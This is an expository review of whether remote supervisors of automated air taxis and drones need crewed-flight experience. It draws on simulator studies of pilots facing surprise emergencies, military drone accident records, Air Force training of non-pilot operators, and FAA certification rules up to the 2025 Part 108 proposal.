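In these experiments, as in Williams's, failures came far more often than they would at work. Skitka's aid made 12 mistakes in about 67 minutes, or one every five or six minutes. A supervisor who watches three half-hour flights at a time for 1,500 hours a year would watch 9,000 flights a year. If the software needs human judgement once in 100,000 flights, as in the starting case of the earlier accident calculation, that supervisor would face one such event about every 11 years and would need over 130 years to face as many as each student did in the experiment.

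Complacency could well be worse at work than in the laboratory. Parasuraman and colleagues saw it develop in about 20 minutes even though failures kept happening, and people would probably be no more alert when failures almost never happened. But an air taxi supervisor has lives to protect, and so has much more at stake than a student in an experiment, as well as regular training and louder alarms. We can't tell from the experiments which of these influences would be stronger after several uneventful years.

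They also cannot show whether the gap between pilots and non-pilots would grow or shrink. Even if pilots start with better checking habits, these may fade until both groups check equally little. An airline captain has spent thousands of hours watching automation work, and may have learned either to keep checking or to stop. A newly licensed commercial pilot may have spent most of their 250 hours in simple aircraft that needed constant attention, and so would have little experience of monitoring through long, uneventful periods.

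A company that employed both pilots and non-pilots could test whether flying experience protects against complacency by inserting simulated failures into ordinary shifts at unannounced times and comparing how many each group caught. The system would have to stop supervisors' responses from reaching real aircraft and end the exercise at once if a real problem appeared. Too many simulated failures could teach supervisors to treat every warning as a test, but one every few weeks would give them regular practice.

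## Whether flying experience helps with rare and unexpected failures

Several simulator experiments have found that experienced airline pilots deal very well with emergencies they have practised but often struggle when the same emergency takes a different form. Flying hours therefore do not guarantee a good response. Because none of the experiments tested non-pilots, they do not show whether pilots respond better than other people would.

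### Four steps after a failure

Suppose a battery starts to overheat on one of the three air taxis a supervisor is monitoring. The supervisor has to notice the problem, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out. If the supervisor can only order the aircraft to hold, divert or land, flying experience could help more with some of these steps than with others.

| Step | What the supervisor does | What flying experience could add |
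|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees the temperature rising, perhaps before an alarm | A habit of scanning, and a sense of which small changes matter |
| Diagnosing | Decides whether the battery or its sensor is faulty | Practice at comparing readings, but little knowledge of this battery |
| Choosing | Picks between holding, diverting and landing | Practice at weighing wind, distance and time |
| Acting | Sends the command, checks that the aircraft obeys and tells the controller | Radio skills, but no use for handling skills |

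The three pilots who reacted early in Williams's experiment are weak evidence that pilots are better at noticing failures. Diagnosis matters less when the supervisor would order a landing for any serious fault, but if the nearest landing site is hazardous, the supervisor has to judge how likely the fault is to be real. Pilots have made similar choices about weather and fuel, so their experience probably helps most in choosing what to do.

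### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when an emergency matched one from their training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society press release, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015).

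The pilots knew the right responses, so they probably struggled to recognise which emergency they had. Geven said that people have to learn this skill and that ordinary drills leave it out. Casner said that people in drills tend to know exactly what is coming and when. Recognition is a large part of a remote supervisor's job, since the software does most of the rest.

### The skills that fade

NASA researchers also tested how well 16 airline pilots could fly a 747 simulator without some of its automation. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Their steering and instrument-scanning skills were largely intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and what they had to do next. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned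 landing without a significant navigation error.

The researchers then turned off the warnings that normally announce instrument faults, and introduced three faults.

| Number of pilots, out of 16 | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading | Wrong airspeed on every display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
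| Strayed from their altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many did not deal with it in time. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked. The test was harder than a real flight in one respect, because the researchers had told the copilot not to offer advice. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar faults.

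These results complicate the case for requiring a licence. Hand skills, which a supervisor cannot use, lasted best, while diagnosis and navigation declined most. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found that pilots who had not flown for four months similarly kept their hand skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations. The airline pilots tested at NASA had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. A supervisor who gave up flying five years ago would have had much less recent practice, so a regulator that wanted pilots for their diagnostic skill would also have to make them keep practising it.

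### What surprise does to trained pilots

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of surprise separately from the effect of an unfamiliar problem. Their 20 airline pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours. After a briefing, the pilots practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, including four stalls, in which the wings lose lift. They then faced the same stall twice, one time knowing it was coming and the other time believing that the researchers had moved on to a study of sensory illusions. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

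| Part of the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

None of the 20 pilots followed the procedure better when the stall surprised them than when they expected it, but all recovered safely and lost an average of only about 200 feet more height. They took about two seconds longer to respond, partly because the researchers had asked them to look away from the flight displays.

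Landman and colleagues excluded anyone with experience of gliding, aerobatics or air force flying. These pilots are the most likely to have dealt with unusual situations in the air, so the experiment cannot show whether wider flying experience protects people from surprise. Its results also do not apply directly to a supervisor, who gives a single order and lets the software carry out the steps. Surprise could still delay that order or lead the supervisor to choose the wrong one.

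Flying experience does not guarantee that a crew will handle a rare failure well. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The crew had thousands of flying hours but did not recognise the stall, and all 228 people aboard died. The aircraft could have flown on safely if the crew had kept it level, and a remote supervisor without a control stick could not have pulled the nose up by hand as the pilot did.

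The following year, an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had just left Singapore. Fragments damaged the wing and the fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The five pilots in the cockpit spent about 50 minutes working through fault messages. They chose not to transfer fuel through pipes that might be damaged, and they tested how the aircraft handled before landing. All 469 people aboard survived.

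A remote supervisor with good information could make some of the Qantas crew's decisions, such as delaying the landing or doubting the computer's advice. But the supervisor could not test the controls and adjust the landing to suit them, so the software would need to do that. The supervisor might also be unable to delay the landing for 50 minutes, as the Qantas crew did, because an air taxi's battery could run out long before then. Removing manual control prevents errors like the one on Flight 447 but also rules out some rescues like the one on Flight 32, and two flights are too few to tell which would be more common.

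### Half an hour of varied practice

In a later experiment, Dutch researchers trained 20 airline pilots for about half an hour on a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that most of them did not know well. All 20 practised with engine and rudder failures. Ten knew which failure was coming and mostly repeated it in the same form. For the other ten, the researchers varied the type of failure, its timing and the wind, and did not say in advance what would go wrong.

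Both groups then had to fly a circuit in which one engine lost power and the rudder became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control. The groups were small, but the difference in landings is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005 on an exact test). Pilots in the predictable group had about 7,600 flying hours on average, but this experience did not make up for their less useful half-hour of training.

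The benefit did not clearly extend to other failures. In a separate test, the airspeed reading became false, a failure neither group had practised. The pilots who identified the problem took about two minutes on average, with no significant difference between the groups. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught pilots how engine and rudder failures behave, not how to handle surprises in general. With so few pilots, though, the test could have missed a smaller general benefit.

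Letting a problem develop during training may also help. Landman (2023) compared pilots who brought on a stall themselves with pilots who had to recover at once from a paused simulation, and concluded that experiencing the progression of a stall improves performance. A company could let trainee supervisors watch a battery fault grow from a slightly odd reading, rather than starting the exercise at the alarm.

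### Beginners who trained with an autopilot

People who learn only to supervise do not practise the tasks that software does for them. *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training* (Blitch, 2012) tested whether automation during training leaves beginners less prepared for a new task. At Colorado State University, 20 students learned three manoeuvres on a Predator simulator, attempting each one 20 times. For half the students, an autopilot controlled pitch and throttle during the second manoeuvre, a turn, so they only had to bank the aircraft. Everyone flew the other manoeuvres by hand. The students then tried five landings, which they had not practised.

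The students who had used the autopilot strayed further from the correct descent path than the others, with an average error of 186 on the simulator's scale compared with 124. They were not significantly worse at following the correct track over the ground, so their weakness was in controlling height, which the autopilot had helped them with. By the fifth landing, the average errors were 132 and 111, and the difference was no longer significant. No student in either group met the landing standard.

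This is weaker evidence against automated training than it appears. Blitch tested three measures of landing accuracy, and the one significant result (p ≈ 0.04) would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. The groups also seem to have differed from the start. On the first manoeuvre, before anyone had used the autopilot, the students who would later use it met the standard on an average of 1.3 of 20 attempts, compared with 5.7 for the others. That difference narrowly missed significance, but it suggests that the autopilot group may have landed worse because they were weaker students.

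Clegg and colleagues, whose work inspired the experiment, had found a similar problem when people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, a task closer to supervision. People whose training included automation that switched itself on did worse once the researchers removed it. Withdrawing it gradually did not solve the problem.

A supervisor who will never steer does not need to practise steering. But one who has always relied on the software's estimate of remaining range may judge range poorly when that estimate is wrong. Trainees should therefore practise any judgement they may have to make without the software. They could do this without learning to fly, since the students who landed better had also trained only on a simulator.

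### Failures that belong to remote operation

Hobbs, Cardoza and Null collected 90 incidents for *C2-Related Incidents Reported by UAS Pilots* by asking 23 remote pilots to recall hazardous events and errors. Many had no close equivalent in a cockpit. One remote pilot's aircraft passed behind a mountain about 90 kilometres from the antenna, lost its link for about a second and went into emergency mode. The pilot had already programmed the right emergency plan, and thought the aircraft might otherwise have been lost. Another pilot came on shift to find that a colleague had set the aircraft to carry on without a link for three hours. The link had gone, and the new pilot did not know where the aircraft was or what it was doing.

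The closest equivalent to a lost link in crewed flying is a radio failure. Pilots learn to follow a set route and altitude when they cannot talk to controllers, so that controllers can predict where they will go. Someone who understands the reason for this rule may take more care over a lost-link plan. But a pilot with a dead radio can still see the weather and steer around it, while a supervisor who has lost the link can only rely on the plan and warn other people.

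Remote pilots told Hobbs and colleagues that the delay on a satellite link caused them to talk over other people on the radio. They would hear a gap in the traffic and press the button, but the gap had already closed. *ATC Human Factors Involved in RPAS Contingency Management in Non-Segregated Airspace* lists both satellite delay and incorrect phraseology among the problems in talking to air traffic controllers. Flight training should reduce phraseology mistakes, but it does not teach people to time their calls around a delay.

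Delayed video is most dangerous to someone steering by it. A supervisor who only orders landings has less need for instant video, but might approve a landing pad without seeing that a van has just entered it. The video may also come from the wrong aircraft. One remote pilot described receiving another aircraft's camera view after a maintenance worker switched that aircraft on. Neither problem arises for people looking out of a cockpit window.

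Flying experience should help more with wrong position data, because instrument pilots learn to check one navigation source against another. But if every position on the map comes from satellite navigation, a supervisor may have no other source to check it against, and jamming could affect all three aircraft at once.

A fault in the ground station can also affect several aircraft at once. One remote pilot recalled that a station lost its link to all its aircraft when a power company cut a line. The backup batteries, which could last at most 18 minutes, ran out before the generators started. The supervisor then has to decide which aircraft to deal with first while the batteries last. Pilots normally command one aircraft at a time, so air traffic controllers may have more relevant experience.

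Hobbs and colleagues did not report whether the 23 remote pilots had flown crewed aircraft, so we cannot tell from their incidents whether that experience helped. Accident investigators sometimes record it. In 2006, a US customs agency's Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console froze. The pilot moved control to a second console without first setting its levers to match those on the first. One lever was in the position that cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had more than 3,000 flying hours but only 27 on the Predator B. This experience did not prevent an error specific to ground stations, but a non-pilot might have made it too. To compare the accident rates of pilots and non-pilots, investigators would need to know how many flights each group had made.

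### General judgement or practice with similar failures

These findings fit two views of what flying experience provides. One is that it builds general judgement, which helps with any problem. The other is that people handle a failure well only if they have practised it or something similar.

The case for general judgement starts from Bainbridge's point that written procedures cannot cover every possibility. In a 2022 review for the FAA, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues expect surprising events to become rarer and more varied as automation improves, so crews will have to adapt. This shows that supervisors need judgement, but they might not have to get it by flying.

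Kochan (2005), in *The Role Of Domain Expertise And Judgment*, tried to separate pilots' judgement from their flying expertise. Good judgement significantly helped pilots deal with unexpected events, and it helped most when their flying expertise was low. If the same is true of supervisors, a regulator would do better to test judgement directly than to infer it from flying hours. However, the finding is about pilots, and even those with little expertise knew something about flying.

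Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens (2015), in *Assessing the structure of non-routine decision processes in airline operations control*, simulated an unfamiliar disruption for airline operations controllers, who reorganise an airline's flights when something disrupts the schedule. The results suggested that successful controllers turned the disruption into a problem they already knew how to solve, rather than reasoning from first principles. What looks like general judgement may therefore depend partly on having met many kinds of problem. Supervisors would meet problems with wind, fuel and diversions by flying, and could meet lost links to the aircraft and software faults in simulator training.

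The experiments offer stronger support for practice with varied examples of similar failures than for flying hours. Pilots with thousands of hours did badly after half an hour of predictable drills, while a similar group given half an hour of varied drills did well. The best remaining argument for pilots is that their wider experience might help them with failures that no instructor thought to include.

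Whichever licence a regulator chooses, the examination should include failures that candidates do not expect. All 18 pilots in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* would have passed a test of the emergencies they had practised, but that test would not have shown how many of them would struggle with the same emergencies in another form.

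## Armed forces that used both pilots and non-pilots

The US Army, Navy and Marine Corps have let enlisted people with no flying experience control drones, while the US Air Force long insisted on trained aircrew. Their accident records cannot show whose operators were better, because the services flew such different aircraft. A closer comparison became possible when the Air Force began training officers to fly the Predator without first making them military pilots, although the standard course still started with flying a light aeroplane.

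### Why the services chose different people

The table gives the rules Weeks found in force around 1999 for the person who controlled each aircraft from its ground station.

| Aircraft | Who could control it | Course on that aircraft | Maximum altitude | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, British Army | Enlisted soldiers | 3 weeks | 8,000 feet | 38 nautical miles |
| Pioneer, US Navy and Marine Corps | Enlisted personnel | 8 weeks | 15,000 feet | 100 nautical miles |
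| Hunter, US Army | Enlisted soldiers | 23 weeks | 15,000 feet | 145 nautical miles |
| Predator, US Air Force | Pilots, or navigators with a commercial licence and an instrument rating | 9 weeks | 25,000 feet | 400 nautical miles |

Predator students needed only nine weeks of training because they had already spent about a year in pilot or navigator training and had then learned to operate a particular military aircraft.

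Weeks explained the difference by the airspace each aircraft used. In March 1999 the FAA declared that it considered military drones to be aircraft, because they increasingly flew outside restricted airspace. The person controlling one therefore needed the qualifications required for that airspace. The Hunter and Pioneer flew low enough and close enough to stay in restricted airspace, where nobody needed an instrument rating. The Predator and Global Hawk routinely flew too high to stay there.

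This explanation has nothing to do with measured skill. It also cannot be the original reason for the Air Force's rule, because the rule was already in a training syllabus of February 1998. Weeks cites a survey from that year in which Predator operators called experience in crewed aircraft essential, but the job already required that experience. Weeks wanted research into whether operators needed it, and Weeks's laboratory was already preparing the work that led to Schreiber and colleagues' simulator experiment.

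In the Navy and Marine Corps, every Pioneer crew had a mission commander who was an aviation officer, such as a pilot or navigator. Marine officers told Weeks that the commander had to understand the risks of operating near crewed aircraft. Only the two armies let a non-commissioned officer take charge. The Pioneer's record therefore partly reflects crews that mixed aviators and non-aviators. An air taxi company could copy this arrangement by having one experienced aviator on duty with several supervisors who have never flown.

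Using non-pilots could save a lot of money. According to Pagan and colleagues, the military spends about $1 million training each aviator who goes on to fly drones, compared with about $347,000 for an enlisted operator of the Shadow, a smaller Army drone.

The Phoenix had the controls most like those Wisk plans. Its operator had no joystick and chose from a menu of altitudes, speeds, headings and set patterns, such as an orbit, which the aircraft then flew by itself. The British Army thought an artillery soldier could learn this in three weeks, and it did not require a flight medical. But the Phoenix spotted targets for artillery and carried no passengers, so the army could accept losses that an air taxi company could not.

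### What the accident records show

Pagan and colleagues claim that the Predator had "significantly more" human-factors accidents than the Shadow, citing *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004). This is an earlier report by the FAA researcher whose experiment on catching failures is described above. Williams counted an accident under human factors if the crew made a mistake or if a poor display, alarm or procedure contributed.

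| Aircraft | Operators | Accidents | Involving human factors | How it landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | Mostly pilots | 12 | 8 (67%) | By hand, using a nose camera |
| Hunter | Enlisted | 32 | 15 (47%) | By hand, from beside the runway |
| Pioneer | Enlisted, under an aviation officer | 239 | 68 (28%) | By hand, from outside the ground station |
| Shadow | Enlisted | 24 | 5 (21%) | Automatically |

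Williams did not compare operators' backgrounds or test the differences for significance. The gap between the Predator and the Shadow is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01 on an exact test), but it measures the share of accidents involving human factors, not how often those accidents happened. Two equally safe crews could produce different shares. For example, two fleets could each have 10 human-factors accidents per 100,000 flying hours. If one also had five accidents from engine failures and the other had 40, human factors would account for 67% of accidents in the first fleet and 20% in the second.

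The Hunter's accident record makes it harder to blame human-factors accidents on the use of pilots. Enlisted soldiers flew it, yet human factors played a part in almost half its accidents, and the difference between that share and the Predator's could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3). The Army used the same kind of people for the Hunter and the Shadow, so their background cannot explain why the Hunter's share was more than twice the Shadow's. Landing probably explains much of that difference. Seven of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents involved a landing error by the external pilot, who had to reverse the left and right controls when the aircraft flew towards them. Landing and take-off errors also accounted for 53 of the Pioneer's 68 human-factors accidents. The Shadow used a launcher and an automatic landing system, which removed those errors, but the landing system failed in six of the Shadow's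 24 accidents.

The services also recorded different accidents. Williams had data on only the Air Force's most serious category of accident, which generally meant at least $1 million of damage, whereas the Army's categories went down to $2,000. A Predator cost $2.4 million without its sensors and a Shadow $325,000, so a crash that destroyed a Shadow could cost less than one that damaged a Predator. Only the Air Force investigated its drone accidents in much detail, and more detailed investigations may find more human error.

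Even accidents with one type of aircraft can be hard to classify. Nullmeyer, Herz and Leonik attributed 12 of 15 Predator accidents between 1997 and 2003 to mechanical causes, according to FlightGlobal. Williams found human factors in eight of the 12 Predator accidents between late 1999 and late 2003, many of which must have been the same ones. If an engine fails and a confusing display makes the crew's response worse, one researcher may blame the engine and another may count both causes, as Williams did.

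### Did pilots show better judgement?

In a 2005 study for the Air Force, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable classified the causes of 221 drone accidents between 1994 and 2003 under one standard system so that they could compare the services. They found human factors in 133 of the accidents. According to Aviation Today, experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators without flight training, and accidents involving poor teamwork were equally frequent in each service. The magazine also reports that the Air Force had a higher proportion of accidents caused by skill-based errors, which people make while doing a practised task without much thought. Most of these errors were mistakes in following procedures.

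The finding about judgement is the most relevant to remote supervisors, because supporters of a licence expect flying to teach judgement above all. If flying experience greatly improved judgement and nothing else, errors of judgement should have caused a smaller share of the Air Force's accidents. But the study included only flights that ended in an accident, so it missed those where good judgement prevented one. If flying experience halved accidents of every kind, errors of judgement would still cause the same share of those that remained. The Air Force's missions were also longer and farther away, and may have required harder decisions.

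The higher share of skill-based errors is equally hard to interpret. Pagan and colleagues suspect that the pilots made these errors out of cockpit habit, but the Predator's controls may also have contributed, since they left more room for such errors than a menu would. Williams describes function keys on which the sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine.

Some mistakes were similar across the services. While handing over control to another ground station, one Predator crew carried out the steps in the wrong order, which turned off the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. After a Shadow crashed on landing, its crew sent it a command to stop its engine, but the damaged aircraft never received it. When the crew took control of a second Shadow without completing the checklist, the pending command went to that aircraft and it crashed too. Flight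 training teaches people to use checklists, but it did not prevent the Predator crew's mistake, and neither accident has a close equivalent in a cockpit.

### When the Predator's pilots became less experienced

Comparing Predator crews over time avoids the problem of comparing different aircraft. Fox News' *Report Human Error Behind Most Predator Crashes* cites Herz's finding that Predator pilots used to arrive after two, three or more tours on a warplane, but that the average had since fallen to one. Over roughly the same period, according to FlightGlobal, accidents caused by human factors rose from at most three of 15 in 1997–2003 to 12 of 15 in 2004–2006. The pilots' declining experience may explain the increase, but the timing alone does not prove it.

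The increase in the share of Predator accidents caused by human factors seems to have come mostly from more reliable aircraft. *Training Interventions to Reduce Predator Crew Errors* (Montijo, Kaiser and colleagues, 2010) reports 32 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours up to 2003 and fewer than 10 by 2006. (FlightGlobal gives 32 as the later rate, but the paper's co-authors include Nullmeyer, who led the original analysis.) If human factors caused at most 20% of accidents in the earlier period and 80% in the later one, the rate of such accidents went from at most about 6 per 100,000 hours to less than 8, while the rate for other causes fell from at least 26 to about 2. These are rough figures based on small numbers of accidents.

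Montijo and colleagues also ranked the most common problems in accidents and in training. Attempting a task without having trained for it ranked second among the human causes of accidents. In the records of 145 students, limited total experience ranked eighth, behind problems such as fixating on one thing, poor planning and poor coordination with the rest of the crew. This is mild evidence that crews needed better preparation for their particular job more than extra hours in other aircraft.

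### Training people only to fly drones

By 2008 the Air Force did not have enough pilots for its drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First UFC Pilots Graduate* describes two solutions it tried. The Air Force sent some people from pilot school to drones after a four-week course with 100 hours of simulation and classes, and intended to send 100 graduates a year this way. It also planned to train non-pilot officers from scratch, starting with a group of ten.

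The second route became a separate career. The first class to come directly from officer training spent more than two months on initial flight training in Pueblo, Colorado, before taking courses in instrument flying and drone operations. Because officers on this route have some training in a crewed aircraft, they are better called direct entrants than non-pilots. Their experience is evidence about whether a much shorter introduction to flying can replace military pilot training, but not about whether operators can do without flying altogether.

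The MQ-9 course gave direct entrants extra practice because some of the techniques were completely new to them, its commander explained in *18X pilots graduate from AF's first MQ-9 Basic Course* (Ika). It also left out take-off and landing, the hardest manual task. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that someone else handled these, while the direct entrants learned to fly the aircraft only over the target area. The Air Force thus made up for their lack of flying experience partly by training them for longer and partly by giving them an easier job.

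Instructors were hopeful about different groups. One at Randolph Air Force Base told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the direct entrants had "no bad habits to break". An instructor with the 11th Reconnaissance Squadron, which trained Predator crews, praised the pilot-school graduates' ability and willingness to learn. Both were giving their impressions of students and did not compare the groups' results.

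The squadron later compared the two groups, using students on both the Predator and the MQ-9. Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2014* (2014) reports that direct entrants needed more check rides (flights on which an examiner tests a student) than people from traditional pilot training. Major Jack Antedomenico concluded that a private pilot licence was a necessary foundation for flying drones.

This is the most direct military evidence in favour of crewed flying experience, because both groups were learning to operate the same aircraft. The result fits Schreiber and colleagues' finding that people with flying experience needed less practice on a simulated Predator. But students who need more tests during training may end up just as competent and safe as those who pass the first time, and a company may find it cheaper to pay for extra tests than to hire licensed pilots. Antedomenico was also based at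 Creech, where crews train for take-off and landing. If direct entrants needed more check rides because they found it hard to land by hand, the result would have little relevance to a supervisor who has no control stick.

Antedomenico called for only a private licence as the foundation, but the traditional students had completed about a year of military pilot training. The comparison therefore did not test the private-licence standard unless it included students with a private licence and no military pilot training. It gives even less support to requiring a commercial licence.

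### Enlisted pilots and the Global Hawk

The Global Hawk is a better guide to remote supervision than the Predator because its operators have no control stick. When Weeks interviewed its test crews in 1998, they expected operators only to monitor the flight and, in exceptional cases, to choose a command such as returning to base or changing altitude. They still recommended recruiting instrument-rated pilots with more than 500 hours and giving them another 200 to 250 hours in a simulator. They thought an operator had to imagine being in the aircraft to recognise when something was wrong, which flying had taught them to do. One said the ideal candidate was an engineer who had also been a pilot.

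The Air Force eventually abandoned that standard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New RPA Training Pipeline Yields Its First Global Hawk Pilots* reports that two direct entrants had arrived and were due to start flying operational missions immediately. The service then opened the job to enlisted people. Its first enlisted trainees began by learning to fly in Pueblo, where two of them flew solo in a light aircraft, according to the magazine's *First Enlisted Solo Flights in 60 Years*. The Air Force announced that three enlisted pilots had finished the general drone course and would next train on the Global Hawk. One was a distinguished graduate in a class of mostly recent university graduates.

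These people qualified with far fewer than 500 hours in crewed aircraft, so the test crews had overestimated the flying experience needed to pass the training, though they may still have been right about emergencies. The Air Force also chose its first enlisted trainees from a very large force, and they included experienced sergeants, so their success does not show how an average recruit would do.

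Flying experience may not help much with some automation failures, as an early Global Hawk accident illustrates. The aircraft had landed at an alternate airport after a temperature problem, and the crew ordered it to taxi. They did not know that a software bug had put a taxi speed of 155 knots in the mission plan. The aircraft accelerated and ran off the runway at a turn, collapsing its nose gear. Any pilot would recognize 155 knots as absurd for taxiing, but only if they saw the number in time. Williams recommended that the display show the intended speed.

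According to the U.S. Air Force's *18X hits major milestone*, some direct entrants have since earned the top rating, command pilot, which requires 15 years as a rated pilot and 3,000 flying hours, the same as for pilots of crewed aircraft. The Air Force has also moved the training course further from its original design. Hawkins, in *RPA Training Next transforms pipeline to competency-based construct*, quotes the programme's director as saying that the old course, modelled on training for the T-6 aeroplane, left too little flexibility. People can clearly have long careers flying drones without having been military pilots first, and the Air Force trusts them enough to keep training more. This does not show whether they have more or fewer accidents per hour than former cockpit pilots.

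### Were the direct entrants equally able?

Any difference in performance between direct entrants and pilots could be due to who volunteers. *Multidimensional Aptitude Battery-Second Edition Intelligence Testing of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Training Candidates* (Swearingen, Chappelle and colleagues, 2015) checks part of this explanation by comparing the intelligence test scores of three groups of Air Force officers who started training between 2008 and 2013. All the officers took the test before training, and the average score for the general population is 100.

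| Group | People | Overall score | Verbal score | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers for drones only | 411 | 120.3 | 117.6 | 120.5 |
| Pilot-school graduates reassigned to drones | 36 | 121.3 | 119.6 | 120.1 |
| Pilot-school graduates assigned to crewed aircraft | 7,248 | 120.6 | 118.6 | 120.0 |

The groups were almost identical. The volunteers' verbal scores were significantly lower, but by only one or two points. The comparison was slightly unfair to the volunteers, because the other two groups no longer included people who had failed pilot school. A large difference in general intelligence is therefore unlikely to explain the extra check rides.

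Other selection effects are possible. The reassigned graduates had wanted to fly crewed aircraft, so they may have been less motivated than the volunteers. The test also did not measure personality, which in Barron and colleagues' study predicted drone pilots' ratings better than mental ability did. The study included only Air Force officers, so it does not show whether the Army's enlisted operators were similar to the Air Force's pilots. The Army required a minimum score on an aptitude test, while the Marine Corps accepted people straight from basic training.

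Training courses select people as well as teach them. Swearingen and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Chappelle and colleagues, in which 108 of 160 people without pilot training passed an introductory flying course for drone pilots. Those who passed scored substantially higher on spatial reasoning, visual reasoning and accuracy than 157 pilots who had transferred from crewed aircraft. The course had already removed a third of the non-pilots, so this doesn't mean that non-pilots are generally better at these things. A regulator could get the same benefit from any course and examination that weak candidates fail, whether or not it takes place in an aircraft.

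### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of pilots and non-pilots would use one type of aircraft and one ground station design, and give both groups the same missions and the same share of landings. Both would take the full course for the job, and researchers would adjust for age, test scores and time on that aircraft. Investigators would apply the same damage threshold to every accident and judge the causes without knowing the operator's background. Most importantly, researchers would measure accidents per flying hour, not just the proportion that involved human error.

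The Air Force is well placed to do this, since it has had former cockpit pilots, pilot-school graduates and direct entrants flying the same drones. To compare two groups with accident rates of r₁ and r₂ per hour, it would need approximately this much flying:

hours per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Suppose, for illustration, that pilots have four serious human-error accidents per 100,000 hours and direct entrants have eight. The Air Force would need about 590,000 hours per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Montijo and colleagues report that the Predator fleet flew 187,393 hours in the 2009 financial year. At that pace, two groups sharing the flying equally would take a little over six years to fly that many hours each. If the Air Force also counted less serious incidents, and this made both rates ten times higher, it would need only a tenth of the hours.

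A training experiment would be quicker. Montijo and colleagues have already run one with 27 classes of Predator students, 540 people in all. They gave some classes a short classroom course built around real accidents, and did not tell the instructors who graded the students which classes had taken it. The course improved students' performance on later training flights. The same method could test whether experience flying an aircraft helps drone operators. For example, the Army could choose half of its new Shadow operators by lottery, send them on a light-aircraft course, give the others the same number of extra hours in the drone simulator, and then stage the same unexpected failures for everyone.

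## The United States proposal to drop the personal certificate for drones

The FAA has now required or proposed all three kinds of qualification for commercial drone flights. Until 2016, the person in charge usually needed a pilot licence. Since then, most people who fly small drones for work have needed only a remote pilot licence. In August 2025, the FAA proposed company qualification for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in its proposed Part 108 rules. Its main argument is that software now does the flying. That is a good reason not to require flying lessons, but the remote pilot licence, which the proposal would drop for these flights, already doesn't require them.

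### From flying lessons to a knowledge test

The original requirement for a pilot's license came from the law, not from research on drone operators. A federal statute forbids anyone to serve as an airman without an airman certificate, and the FAA counts drones as aircraft. In 2012 Congress allowed some drones to fly without the usual airworthiness certificate, but the FAA concluded that it could not exempt their operators from needing an airman certificate. The only certificates for flying were for crewed aircraft, so the film companies that received the first exemptions in 2014 had to use licensed pilots. DroneLife, a trade news site, counts this among the period's "crazy requirements".

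The FAA created a new certificate for operators of small drones. In its proposal for Part 107, the FAA (2015) argued that training for crewed aircraft would teach these operators many skills they would not need. It proposed a knowledge test without a flight test, partly because a drone that weighs less than 55 pounds, carries nobody and stays in its operator's sight can do only limited harm. Part 107 took effect in August 2016, and the FAA has since registered more than 480,000 remote pilots.

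Ten years later, in the Part 108 proposal, the FAA explained the test differently. DroneXL quotes it as saying that people who fly under Part 107 are often individuals who may not know the rules on airspace or flying over people, so someone has to check that they do. On this account, the certificate shows that a person knows the rules and was never evidence of flying skill. Better software reduces the need for that skill but does much less to ensure that a person knows the rules. It can enforce some rules itself, however, such as by keeping a drone out of closed airspace.

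In 2022 the FAA's advisory committee on BVLOS flight recommended keeping the remote pilot certificate and adding a BVLOS rating to it. The FAA was still reviewing the committee's recommendations in 2023, according to the Department of Transportation's *UAS Beyond Visual Line-of-Sight Operations*, a request for public comment. In 2025 the FAA instead proposed requiring no personal certificate.

### Two jobs without a certificate

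Part 108 would divide a remote pilot's responsibilities between two people and their company. The operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety and security of all the company's drones. The flight coordinator would oversee particular flights and intervene if necessary. Both would need training for their roles, but neither would need an airman or remote pilot certificate, according to *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. They would not need an FAA medical certificate either.

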